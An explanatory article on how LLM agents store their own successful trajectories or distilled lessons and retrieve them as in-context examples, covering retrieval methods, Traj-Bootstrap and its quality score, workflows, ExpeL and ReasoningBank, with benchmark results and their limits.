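# Reusing successful reasoning traces as in-context examples, and why a strategy that worked before can fail on a new task

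## What does it mean to reuse an earlier solution as an example?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and in ordinary use those weights no longer change. Solving a hard problem therefore leaves the weights as they were, and the model starts from scratch on the next similar problem unless a person or a program puts the earlier solution into its prompt, the text it receives along with the request. Reusing a solution as an example means deliberately including it in the prompt for a new problem. This often raises the success rate on the new problem, but under some conditions it lowers it.

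### What a prompt can teach

The prompt has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands, which leaves room for long records of earlier work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a function from a prompt to an answer. Anything that should carry over from one call to the next must therefore be in the next prompt, whatever the window's size.

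In-context learning means using material in the prompt to do a task better, without changing the weights. The material is often a demonstration, which is a solved example such as an English sentence with its French translation. Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts (an instruction alone), one-shot prompts (one demonstration) and few-shot prompts (typically 10 to 100). GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They left open whether the model learns a task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. Van Duijn and colleagues lean towards recognition, in which the examples activate knowledge already in the weights. If that is right, a badly chosen example may activate the wrong knowledge.

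A demonstration can also include the steps that lead to the answer, which are called a reasoning trace. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated the difference with a word problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the demonstration gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27. When the demonstration spelled out the arithmetic, the model did the same for the apples and reached the correct answer, 9.

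Reasoning models write out intermediate steps without being shown an example. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its weights to reward correct answers. Because these models already produce long traces, a borrowed trace is useful only if it adds something to what the model would do without it.

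### Agents and their trajectories

An agent is a model that acts, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds each prompt, carries out the model's actions and keeps track of what has happened. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common design. The model writes a thought ("the mug is probably in a cupboard"), then an action ("open cupboard 1"), and the environment returns an observation ("cupboard 1 contains a plate"). The harness adds all three to the context for the next step. Thoughts don't change the environment, but are meant to help the model plan and keep track of its progress.

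The full record of an attempt is a trajectory. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as

$$\tau = (g, p, \{(o_t, r_t, a_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}, s)$$

where *g* is the goal, *p* the agent's initial plan, and *o*, *r* and *a* the observation, reasoning and action at each of *T* steps. The last element, *s*, is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

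### The reuse cycle

Systems that reuse trajectories differ in many details, but most follow the same cycle. Suppose an agent works in a simulated kitchen.

1. **Solve.** The agent receives the task "heat the egg" and the harness records every step. The store, the collection of past records, need not be empty at this point: Sarukkai and colleagues began with 18 human-provided trajectories for their household tasks.
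2. **Judge the outcome.** A simulator can report success or failure itself. Elsewhere a person or another model has to decide. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested a language model as judge alongside a stricter check against the correct answer, which stood in for a human reviewer.
3. **Store.** Sarukkai and colleagues keep only successes. A failed trajectory usually contains some good steps, and using it would require sorting them from the bad ones.
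4. **Retrieve.** A new task arrives, "heat the mug". The harness compares it with the stored tasks and selects the most similar few. The three agents that Xiong and colleagues studied retrieve one, three and four records; the household agent of Sarukkai and colleagues retrieves six.
5. **Place in the prompt.** The harness copies the selected records in as demonstrations. The template that Sarukkai and colleagues use introduces them as examples from episodes that achieved similar goals.
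6. **Solve the new task.** Some agents repeat steps 4 and 5 along the way. Sarukkai and colleagues search again at every step, using the goal, the plan and the latest piece of reasoning, and insert only a short stretch around the closest match.
7. **Judge and store again.** The new record becomes available for later tasks.

Because of the last step, solutions already in the store influence the ones added later. The solution to the egg task shapes the solution to the mug task, which may in turn shape a third, and an error the judge misses can spread the same way.

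### How a program finds a similar task

Retrieval needs a number for how alike two tasks are, and there are two usual ways to get one. The first uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures their similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

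Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "heat the mug" has the vector (3, 4), "warm the cup" has (4, 3) and "find the book" has (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5. The cosine between "heat the mug" and "warm the cup" is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Between "heat the mug" and "find the book" it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. For the task "heat the mug", the program would therefore retrieve the record for "warm the cup", although the two descriptions share only the word "the".

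The second way counts matching words. Its standard formula is BM25, which adds up a score for every word *t* of the query *q* that occurs in the stored text *d*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f\,(k_1 + 1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the length of *d*, and avgdl is the average length of the stored texts. The constants *k*₁ and *b* limit how much repeated words add to the score and correct for length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. In the version van Duijn and colleagues give, it is the logarithm of the number of texts divided by the number that contain the word.

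A store might hold four descriptions: "heat the egg", "clean the mug", "warm the cup" and "find the book". Each has three words with no repeats, so the long fraction equals 1 and the score depends only on IDF. For the query "heat the mug", "the" is in all four descriptions and scores log(4/4) = 0. "Heat" and "mug" are each in one description and score log(4/1), about 1.39 with natural logarithms. "Heat the egg" and "clean the mug" tie at 1.39, and "warm the cup" gets 0.

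Word matching scores the two records equally, even though the record for the egg shows how to use the microwave, which the new task requires, and the record for the mug shows how to use the sink. Embeddings catch synonyms, but they still compare descriptions of the tasks, not the steps that solved them. Designers can add other information to the comparison. In the household tasks, Sarukkai and colleagues also match on the task's category, such as heating or cleaning, and average the similarities.

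### Kinds of task and kinds of reuse

On a single-answer problem, such as a competition mathematics question, the model writes its reasoning and one final answer, and any feedback comes afterward. The reusable record is a reasoning trace. In a multi-step agent task, the environment responds after every action, often revealing only part of its state, and the agent must adjust as it goes. A trajectory from such a task contains a method, but also facts about one particular setting, for instance that the mug was in cupboard 1, which may not be true in the next kitchen.

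Whether a task is one-shot or multi-step depends partly on how the model works on it. Sarukkai and colleagues cite SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, as an instance of one-shot code generation. Coding agents now do the same tasks in several steps, reading files, running tests and revising.

Reuse across tasks also differs from repeated attempts at one task. Reflexion, a 2023 method, lets an agent use feedback from a failed attempt when it tries the same task again. Other methods sample several solutions and keep the best. With a fixed set of human examples, Sarukkai and colleagues' household agent succeeded on 73% of tasks at the first attempt and on 92% within three attempts. The extra successes came from trying again, without experience from other tasks. In practice, such gains require a way to tell which attempt worked.

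Some evaluations mix memory of earlier tasks with transfer to new ones. Sarukkai and colleagues point to RAP, a 2024 agent that makes several passes over the same set of tasks, learning from some test tasks before it is evaluated on others. To measure transfer, they fill their store of examples only from training tasks and test on separate tasks. Without that separation, a high score can reflect memory of particular tasks.

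A few benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur throughout this literature:

| Benchmark | The task | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Find, clean, heat, cool or move household objects by typed commands in a simulated home | Multi-step |
| WebShop | Find and buy the product that matches a written request in a simulated online shop | Multi-step |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out elementary-school science experiments in a text simulation | Multi-step |
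| AppWorld | Complete everyday digital errands by writing code that operates simulated apps | Multi-step |
| ARC-AGI | Infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Single answer |
| AIME | Solve US high-school competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 | Single answer |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Single answer |
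| SWE-bench | Fix reported issues in real open-source software so that the project's tests pass | Multi-step for agents |

### Where the idea came from

The reuse cycle predates language models and goes back to case-based reasoning, which AI researchers developed in the 1980s. They drew partly on theories of human memory and partly wanted an alternative to expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules. A case-based program instead kept a library of solved cases, in fields such as law, medical diagnosis and engineering design. Aamodt and Plaza (1994) gave the cycle its standard form in *Case-Based Reasoning*. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) summarises it in four steps: the program retrieves relevant cases, reuses the knowledge in them, revises the proposed solution to suit the new problem, and retains the result as a new case.

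Hatalis and colleagues trace case-based reasoning to the assumption that similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Language-model agents that reuse earlier solutions rely on the same assumption, but many of them have no separate revision step. The harness puts the old record in the prompt, and the model is supposed to adapt it while writing the new solution. The book chapter *CBR in Context* describes a case-based reasoner as learning to avoid past failures as well as to reuse past successes, but these agents often store only successful trajectories, which help only with reusing successes.

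Since 2020, few-shot prompting has let people reuse a case without writing code to adapt it. Chain-of-thought prompting, as Wei and colleagues named it, adds reasoning steps to the demonstrations. It raised GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 16% to 47%. Accuracy was no better than with ordinary prompting when the reasoning came after the answer, or when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning. But Wei and colleagues used the same eight hand-written demonstrations for nearly all their arithmetic tests, so they did not select examples to suit each problem.

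ReAct extended the approach to agents. Yao and colleagues prompted a model with one or two human-written trajectories and beat systems trained on thousands of task instances, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop. They credited the alternation of reasoning and action and reported that the choice of examples made little difference. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the success on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the example tasks and the test tasks, and shows that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt the method's performance. If this is right, some of what looked like better reasoning came from well-matched examples.

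Synapse is an agent that operates a computer through web pages, using complete successful trajectories as examples. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Synapse* that earlier agents of this type were given either a high-level plan or a series of multiple-choice questions, neither of which conveyed a whole course of action. For the task of deleting a file with a given extension, a trajectory shows the agent listing the files, reading the name on the screen and typing the command that removes it. Synapse chooses which trajectories to show by searching for similar task descriptions and starting screens. On MiniWoB++, a suite of small web tasks, it succeeded 99.2% of the time across 64 tasks with demonstrations from only 48 of them.

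Retrieval accounts for only part of the improvement. On Mind2Web, which uses real websites, Zheng and colleagues added their components one at a time and compared each version with the previous best prompting method. Trimming irrelevant material from the pages brought a 32% relative gain in correct steps, adding whole trajectories raised the gain to 50%, and adding the searchable memory raised it to 56%. That memory had a fixed size. Sarukkai and colleagues let theirs grow from the agent's own successes, which restores the step that Aamodt and Plaza called retaining.

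## How does an agent build up and search a store of its own solved tasks?

An agent that stores its own successes needs a rule for what to store and a way to find the right record for a new task. Sarukkai and colleagues, whose household agent was described earlier, studied both in a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and they tested it on three sets of tasks. One was ALFWorld, the simulated home. In InterCode-SQL, the agent explores database tables with trial queries, then writes a query that answers a question in plain English. In Wordcraft, a simplified version of the puzzle game Little Alchemy, it combines elements to produce a target element.

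### Searching for a plan, then searching again at every step

Suppose the goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. The harness compares the new goal with the goals in the store and puts the closest matches in the prompt, each as a goal and the plan that went with it.
2. The model writes its own plan: find a mug, heat it in the microwave, take it to the cabinet.
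3. The harness searches the store again, this time with the goal, the plan and the first observation, which lists the furniture in the room.
4. With these new examples in the prompt, the model reasons about what to do: a mug is probably on the countertop.
5. The harness searches with the goal, the plan and that piece of reasoning.
6. The model reads the latest examples and chooses an action, "go to countertop 1". The environment returns an observation.
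7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps, of which it has 30 on ALFWorld. The examples from step 5 also serve for the next round of reasoning, so each round needs only one search.

On InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft, where a task takes only a few actions, the agent skips the plan.

The search in step 5 has two stages. The program first ranks whole trajectories by the average of two cosine similarities, one between the goals and one between the plans. For example, a store might hold a record for heating an egg and a record for cleaning a mug, with both goals scoring 0.80 against the new one. If the plans score 0.90 and 0.50, the averages are 0.85 and 0.65, so the egg record ranks higher even though the short task descriptions scored the same.

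In each selected trajectory, the program then finds the step whose reasoning is most like the model's latest reasoning, and copies that step and up to two steps on either side. While the agent is looking for the mug, the excerpt shows the earlier agent looking for the egg. Once the agent has the mug, the excerpt shifts to the steps involving the microwave. The goal and plan do not change during an episode, so the selected trajectories stay the same and only the excerpts change. Sarukkai and colleagues match on reasoning because observations can have a format specific to one environment, while a general-purpose embedding model handles ordinary sentences well.

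Both ideas have forerunners from 2024. The window around a matching step resembles the retrieval in *RAP* (Kagaya, 2024), an agent that stores past experiences and looks them up by their similarity to the present context. Matching on reasoning comes from *TRAD* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes three problems with showing complete trajectories, as Synapse did. Tasks with similar descriptions can need entirely different solutions, long trajectories may not fit in the context window, and most steps of a retrieved trajectory are irrelevant to the current decision, yet the model may copy from them.

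Their agent therefore retrieves individual steps. A language model first writes a thought for every step of a set of expert trajectories, which usually contain only actions. During a new task, the agent writes a thought about its current state, and the program finds the steps with the closest thoughts, each from a different trajectory. Single steps did not work well enough, so Zhou and colleagues add the neighbouring steps and mark each with its position relative to the match. On ALFWorld, this agent succeeded on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for an agent that saw whole retrieved trajectories, a difference of about four of the 134 test tasks.

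Retrieving new examples at every step does not always help. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared it with a single retrieval at the start, using small open models and a store of scripted expert trajectories. With four records in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3 solved 64.2% of ALFWorld tasks with one retrieval and 63.8% with retrieval at every step. Retrieving at every step gained 7 points on one group of task types but lost 9 on the other. The researchers suspect "context churn", in which the agent's earlier actions remain in the prompt while the examples that led to them disappear. Their agent replaced complete trajectories at each step, so the result may not apply to a design that keeps the same records and moves a window along them. Sarukkai and colleagues used step-level retrieval in all their main comparisons, so their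 results measure the effect of the store's contents, not of how often the agent searches it.

### Why only successes go into the store

In the simplest version of the method, which Sarukkai and colleagues call Traj-Bootstrap, the agent works through a list of training tasks, and the harness adds the whole trajectory to the store whenever the agent succeeds. Better examples lead to more successes, which supply more examples. Sarukkai and colleagues compare this to reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method that imitates past actions in proportion to the reward they earned. In Traj-Bootstrap, a successful trajectory has weight 1 and a failed one has weight 0.

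Keeping failed attempts in the store and labeling them as failures may not stop a model from repeating them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) put ten earlier attempts at a programming problem in the prompt of Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, and counted how often a new answer had the same code structure as one of them. Showing the attempts raised the share of matching answers from 16.3% to 34.3%. The share matching the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while the share matching the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding the true scores to the prompt lowered the worst attempt's share to 2.5% and raised the best's to 3.0%, but the worst was still more than three times as likely to reappear as when the model had not seen it.

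These were repeated attempts at one problem, which a model is more likely to copy than a record from a different task. In the same experiments, however, scrambled trajectories improved performance about as much as intact ones, so an example's correctness may matter less than its relevance. Training can also affect whether past failures help. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on tasks with retrieved trajectories already in the prompt. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, such a model did better on a second attempt when it could see its own first attempts, although all 61 had failed. On ScienceWorld, seeing its own first attempts made it worse. For a model without special training, discarding failures is the cautious choice, and an unfiltered store can pass errors from one task to the next.

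Success is still a coarse test for what to store. An agent may open six wrong cupboards and misread an observation, then recover and finish in time, and the harness stores the whole attempt, including the mistakes. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful trajectories led to failures when the agent retrieved them, because the original attempt had succeeded despite bad decisions. They added two refinements to address this.

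### Copying the best store over the worst

The first refinement, database selection, is motivated by how much the quality of the store varies between runs of the same procedure. The model's output is partly random, so two runs collect different early trajectories. These influence the later ones, so small differences grow.

Five agents therefore work through the training tasks in parallel, each with its own store and all starting from the same human-written examples. After 10 tasks, then 20, 40, 80 and so on, the program compares the agents' success rates since the previous checkpoint. It replaces the least successful agent's store with a copy of the most successful agent's store. The two stores then diverge as their agents solve further tasks. The technique comes from population-based training, which replaces weaker neural networks with copies of stronger ones during training.

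Judging a store as a whole takes into account how many situations its records cover together, which judging them one by one can miss. But the first comparison uses only ten tasks, so one lucky success raises an agent's success rate by 10 percentage points. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute occasional dips in performance at small store sizes to this noise.

### Scoring each record by what happened when the agent used it

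Deleting a whole store also deletes any good trajectories in it. The second refinement, exemplar selection, scores the trajectories individually. While the agents work through the training tasks, the program logs which trajectories each task retrieved, how many times, and whether the task ended in success. The quality score of a trajectory *τ* is

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}(\tau)} o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}(\tau)} f_i(\tau)}$$

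where *R*(*τ*) is the set of tasks that retrieved *τ*, *f*ᵢ(*τ*) is the number of times task *i* retrieved it, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed. *Q* is thus the share of a trajectory's retrievals that took place in successful tasks.

Suppose three tasks retrieved a trajectory 4, 1 and 5 times, and the first and third succeeded while the second failed. Then

$$Q = \frac{1 \times 4 + 0 \times 1 + 1 \times 5}{4 + 1 + 5} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

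An unweighted average would be 2/3, or about 0.67. The failure has little weight because that task retrieved the trajectory only once. A trajectory that fewer than three tasks have retrieved gets the average success rate over all tasks, since one or two outcomes are too few to judge it by. At the end, for each training task, the program gathers the successful trajectories from all five stores and keeps the one with the highest *Q*. The selected trajectories form a new, combined store.

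*Q* measures an association between a trajectory and success, which doesn't show that the trajectory caused the success. Similar tasks retrieve similar records, so a record of an easy task is mostly retrieved for other easy tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds at putting a single mug on a desk 95% of the time, with or without help. A record retrieved on those tasks will score around 0.95 even if the model ignores it, while a record that raises success on a harder type of task from 40% to 60% would score 0.60. The outcome also counts toward the scores of all six records that an ALFWorld agent retrieves at a time, whichever of them the model followed. Because the agent searches at every step, a failed attempt that uses all 30 steps can add more retrievals to the sum than a quick success.

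The selection rule removes part of the problem because it compares only trajectories for the same training task, never a record of an easy task with a record of a hard one. Trajectories for the same task have the same goal, so they will tend to be retrieved for similar later tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues also tested the score directly by building one store from the highest-scoring successful trajectory for each task and another from the lowest-scoring successful one. The high-scoring store gave better results on new tasks at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and at smaller sizes on InterCode-SQL, so *Q* does help identify which successes make good examples. Measuring the effect of one particular record would require running the same tasks repeatedly with and without it, which would take too many runs to be practical for every record in a store of thousands.

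### What the store added

Sarukkai and colleagues ran each version five times with different random seeds. The baseline is the same agent with a fixed store of human-written trajectories (18 for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft). The gains therefore measure what the agent's own experience adds to a handful of good examples, rather than to an agent with no memory. The table gives average success rates in percent. In the last four rows, the baseline agent may try each test task several times, and any one success counts.

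| Agent, all with GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human examples, one attempt | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Store grown from own successes | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Grown store, copying best over worst | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Grown store, keeping highest *Q* | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Grown store, both refinements | 93 | 82 | 69 |
| Fixed human examples, 2 attempts | 87 | 78 | 62 |
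| Fixed human examples, 3 attempts | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Fixed human examples, 4 attempts | 94 | 81 | 66 |
| Fixed human examples, 5 attempts | 96 | 82 | 72 |

Saving successes alone brought 16 of the 20 points of improvement on ALFWorld, or about 21 more of the 134 test tasks. On InterCode-SQL, the gain of 4 points is about 9 of 234 tasks. Of the refinements, copying stores added 2 points on ALFWorld and nothing elsewhere. Scoring by *Q* added 8 points on Wordcraft, where it worked better alone than with copying. Differences of a point or two are within the variation between runs, which was about 3 points either way for the best ALFWorld result.

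With its grown store, the agent did about as well in one attempt as the baseline did in two or three. The baseline with five attempts matched or beat every version of the store. But retrying costs extra money and requires a success signal on every new task, whereas the store needs that signal only while it is growing. Growing the store is also expensive. The experiments took roughly 2 million model calls for ALFWorld, 200,000 for InterCode-SQL and 500,000 for Wordcraft, and cost about $3,000 in total.

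The other alternative was a larger model. With the fixed human examples, GPT-4o solved 88% of the ALFWorld tasks, 15 points more than GPT-4o-mini. In one passage, Sarukkai and colleagues credit simple accumulation with a 20-point gain and conclude that it clearly beats the upgrade. Their results table shows a 16-point gain for simple accumulation, to 89%, which is about the same as GPT-4o's 88%. The 20-point gain came from the version with both refinements. The comparison covers only ALFWorld and doesn't include GPT-4o with a store built from its own solved tasks, so it can't show whether the two gains would add up.

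The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the trajectories in the best store. With no examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned agent reached 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft, close to the results with retrieval. The trajectories are evidently useful both as training data and as examples in the prompt. A store is easier to change, though, since adding or deleting a record takes no training.

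### Where the gains run out

Most of the improvement on all three benchmarks came within the first quarter of the training tasks. On ALFWorld, simple accumulation raised success to 84% after 100 of the 3,500 available tasks, which was 11 points of the eventual 16-point gain. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that as a store grows, the agent retrieves each new trajectory less often, so each one influences fewer decisions. After the same 100 tasks, each refinement reached 86% on its own, but the two combined reached 81%, less than simple accumulation.

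Results varied widely between runs, even with identical tasks and procedures. Within a run, success on the test tasks sometimes fell after the agent added new trajectories. On Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty store improved as it collected successes, but after 4,000 training tasks it still performed worse than one that started with a few human-written trajectories. Later trajectories seem to follow the reasoning style of the early examples.

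The most important limit is that the training and test tasks in each benchmark come from the same source, although Sarukkai and colleagues kept the two sets strictly apart. For InterCode-SQL, they divided 1,034 database questions at random. The Wordcraft test tasks have target elements that do not occur in training, but every task in both sets takes at most two combinations. The ALFWorld test set is labelled "out-of-distribution", yet its tasks belong to the same six categories as the training tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. When the agent has to heat a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen, its store will almost certainly contain many records of heating something.

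Ferraz and colleagues make the same criticism of the standard test sets for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their evidence is that a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.1% on the ALFWorld test set, above the 89.6% of a hand-written expert program. In their own train-test split, where the test tasks include types absent from training, a store without records of the tested type helped far less. The figures in the table above therefore measure how much an agent gains from practice on a kind of task it will meet again.

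### Stronger models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a much more capable model might not gain as much. No study covered here repeats the experiment on a 2026 frontier model, but two from late 2025 come close in different ways.

In the first, by some of the same researchers, a strong model fills the store and a weaker one uses it. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Distillation with Self-Consistency Cascades*, collected trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini retrieve from them at every step. On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1-mini scored 18% without examples and 87% with them, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 89%. On AppWorld, the set of digital errands, it rose from 28% to 55%, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open model Llama-3.3-70B also improved, from 50% to 87% on ALFWorld and from 11% to 32% on AppWorld.

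These gains look much larger than those of the earlier study, largely because the comparison starts from no examples. An agent without examples has to guess how to phrase its commands, and even a poor example shows it the format. As in the earlier study, returns diminished as the store grew. The agent reached 84% on ALFWorld with 100 trajectories, and 500 added only about 3 points. A larger store also made the agent cheaper to run, because closer matches let it finish in fewer steps. On ALFWorld, the cost fell from 58% of the stronger model's with 20 trajectories to 43% with 500.

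A second study, *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), gave stronger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude, a stream of tasks and a simple memory called ExpRAG. After each task, ExpRAG stored the problem, the model's answer and whether it was correct. For the next task, it retrieved the most similar records. Unlike Traj-Bootstrap, it also keeps failures and labels them. On a set of single-answer tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 0.54 to 0.59 with ExpRAG, while eight more elaborate memory systems by other researchers scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

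The results behind the average vary widely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 55% to 70%, but on the 2024 AIME competition problems it stayed at 17%. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, and a store has less room to improve the success rate of a model that is already strong without help. On ALFWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 already solved 89% of the tasks, a store could add at most 11 percentage points.

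## In what shorter forms can an earlier solution be stored?

The stores described so far mostly hold complete trajectories. Many designers have a model write a distilled lesson, which is a shorter text based on a trajectory, such as a rule, a tip or a list of steps. They store the lesson instead of the trajectory or alongside it.

One reason to store a solution in a shorter form is to reduce prompt length, because the harness resends the whole prompt to the model for every action. Six retrieved trajectories of 3,000 tokens each add 18,000 tokens to every call and 540,000 over a 30-step task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes raw trajectories as often "too lengthy and noisy" to apply directly.

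The other motive is the hope that general advice will help with more new tasks than a complete solution would. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, give the example of buying dry cat food on Amazon and having it delivered to a particular address. Hardly any later task will match that one, but many will involve searching for a product on Amazon. They also suspect that a complete example biases an agent toward page elements like those in the example.

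A drawback of shortening a solution is that a model has to decide what made it succeed, often from a single attempt. Most of the gains from these shorter forms were reported by the people who designed them, and independent tests against whole trajectories are a stricter check.

### Workflows

A workflow is a list of steps for a routine that recurs across tasks. Wang and colleagues give each workflow a short description of its purpose, and each step includes a description of the current page, the agent's reasoning and the action. A language model extracts the workflows from trajectories. It is instructed to find recurring parts of tasks and replace particular values with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The agent can prepare workflows from solved training tasks or collect them as it works. In the second case, another model judges each attempt, and only accepted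 attempts yield workflows. Each website has its own collection of workflows, small enough to include in full in the prompt.

Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first extracted "find a place by its name" and then extended it to "get the zip code of a place".

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites. Their agent succeeded on 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent that worked without human help succeeded on 23.5%, or 15.0% when it saw the pages in the same format as theirs. An agent given 14 workflows written by human experts succeeded on 33.0%. WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, so the solution to one task can nearly solve another. The researchers therefore also tested a subset with one task per template, where their agent succeeded on 33.2% of the tasks and the earlier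 agent, using the matching format, on 20.5%.

It is less clear that the abstraction produced these gains. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's extraction with a simple program that removed duplicate trajectories and invalid steps but kept whole action sequences with their particular values. This version did just as well on WebArena, at 35.6%. On Mind2Web, abstract workflows did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct against 43.4%. Workflows picked at random from unrelated kinds of website also did surprisingly well on Mind2Web, where the agent got 32.6% of steps right in unfamiliar domains, against 35.5% with workflows it had built from the test websites themselves. An older agent without workflows got 18.6%, but it also presented pages to the model differently. Much of the gain over that agent therefore can't come from knowing a particular site's routines.

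Workflows can also mislead an agent. Wang and colleagues observed that agents had trouble recognizing when to depart from a workflow. They also tried turning workflows into single commands that run a fixed series of actions, but a command for booking flights failed when the site responded to "New York" with a list of nearby airports, because the command had no step for reading the list and choosing an airport.

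### Lessons from failures as well as successes

A workflow comes only from success. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, built an agent that also learns from failure, in three stages.

1. The agent attempts each training task and retries after a failure by the Reflexion method, up to a fixed number of times. The store keeps all the attempts.
2. GPT-4 reads the attempts and maintains a list of rules. It sees either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or several successes on different tasks. It can add a rule, edit one, vote for it or vote against it. A new rule starts with a score of two, edits and votes in favour raise the score, votes against lower it, and a rule that reaches zero disappears.
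3. On a new task, the agent sees the full list of rules along with the successful trajectories whose tasks are most similar.

The votes are GPT-4's judgments of the rules, made while it reads more training attempts, whereas the quality score *Q* described earlier depends on whether the agent succeeded when it retrieved a record.

With GPT-3.5 as the acting model, ExpeL improved on a ReAct agent with fixed examples, raising success from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Zhao and colleagues also tested the rules and the trajectories separately. On HotpotQA, the rules alone gave 36% and the trajectories alone 31%. On ALFWorld, the rules gave 50% and the trajectories 55%, and on WebShop the two were about equal. They explain that question answering benefits from general guidance on how to read search results, while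 the household tasks in ALFWorld depend on getting specific actions right.

One rule advised the agent to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. An agent with this rule looked for a pan on the stove burners first, while the agent without it tried drawers and cabinets. Another test suggests that rules can carry over to other tasks. GPT-4 rewrote the HotpotQA rules for FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that uses the same Wikipedia tool, and success rose from 63% to 70%. When GPT-4 rewrote the rules without examples of the new task, success reached only 65%. Results also depend on who writes the rules. On HotpotQA, success was 32% with rules extracted by GPT-3.5, and the same with rules the researchers wrote by hand.

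ReasoningBank, a system by Ouyang and colleagues, starts with an empty memory and fills it while working through the test tasks in order, so it needs no training tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without being given the correct answer, and then writes several short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The items record strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, the program uses embeddings to find the most similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

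Ouyang and colleagues compared this with Synapse, which retrieves whole trajectories, and with Agent Workflow Memory. The table shows success rates in percent on WebArena, excluding the map tasks.

| Model | No memory | Whole trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

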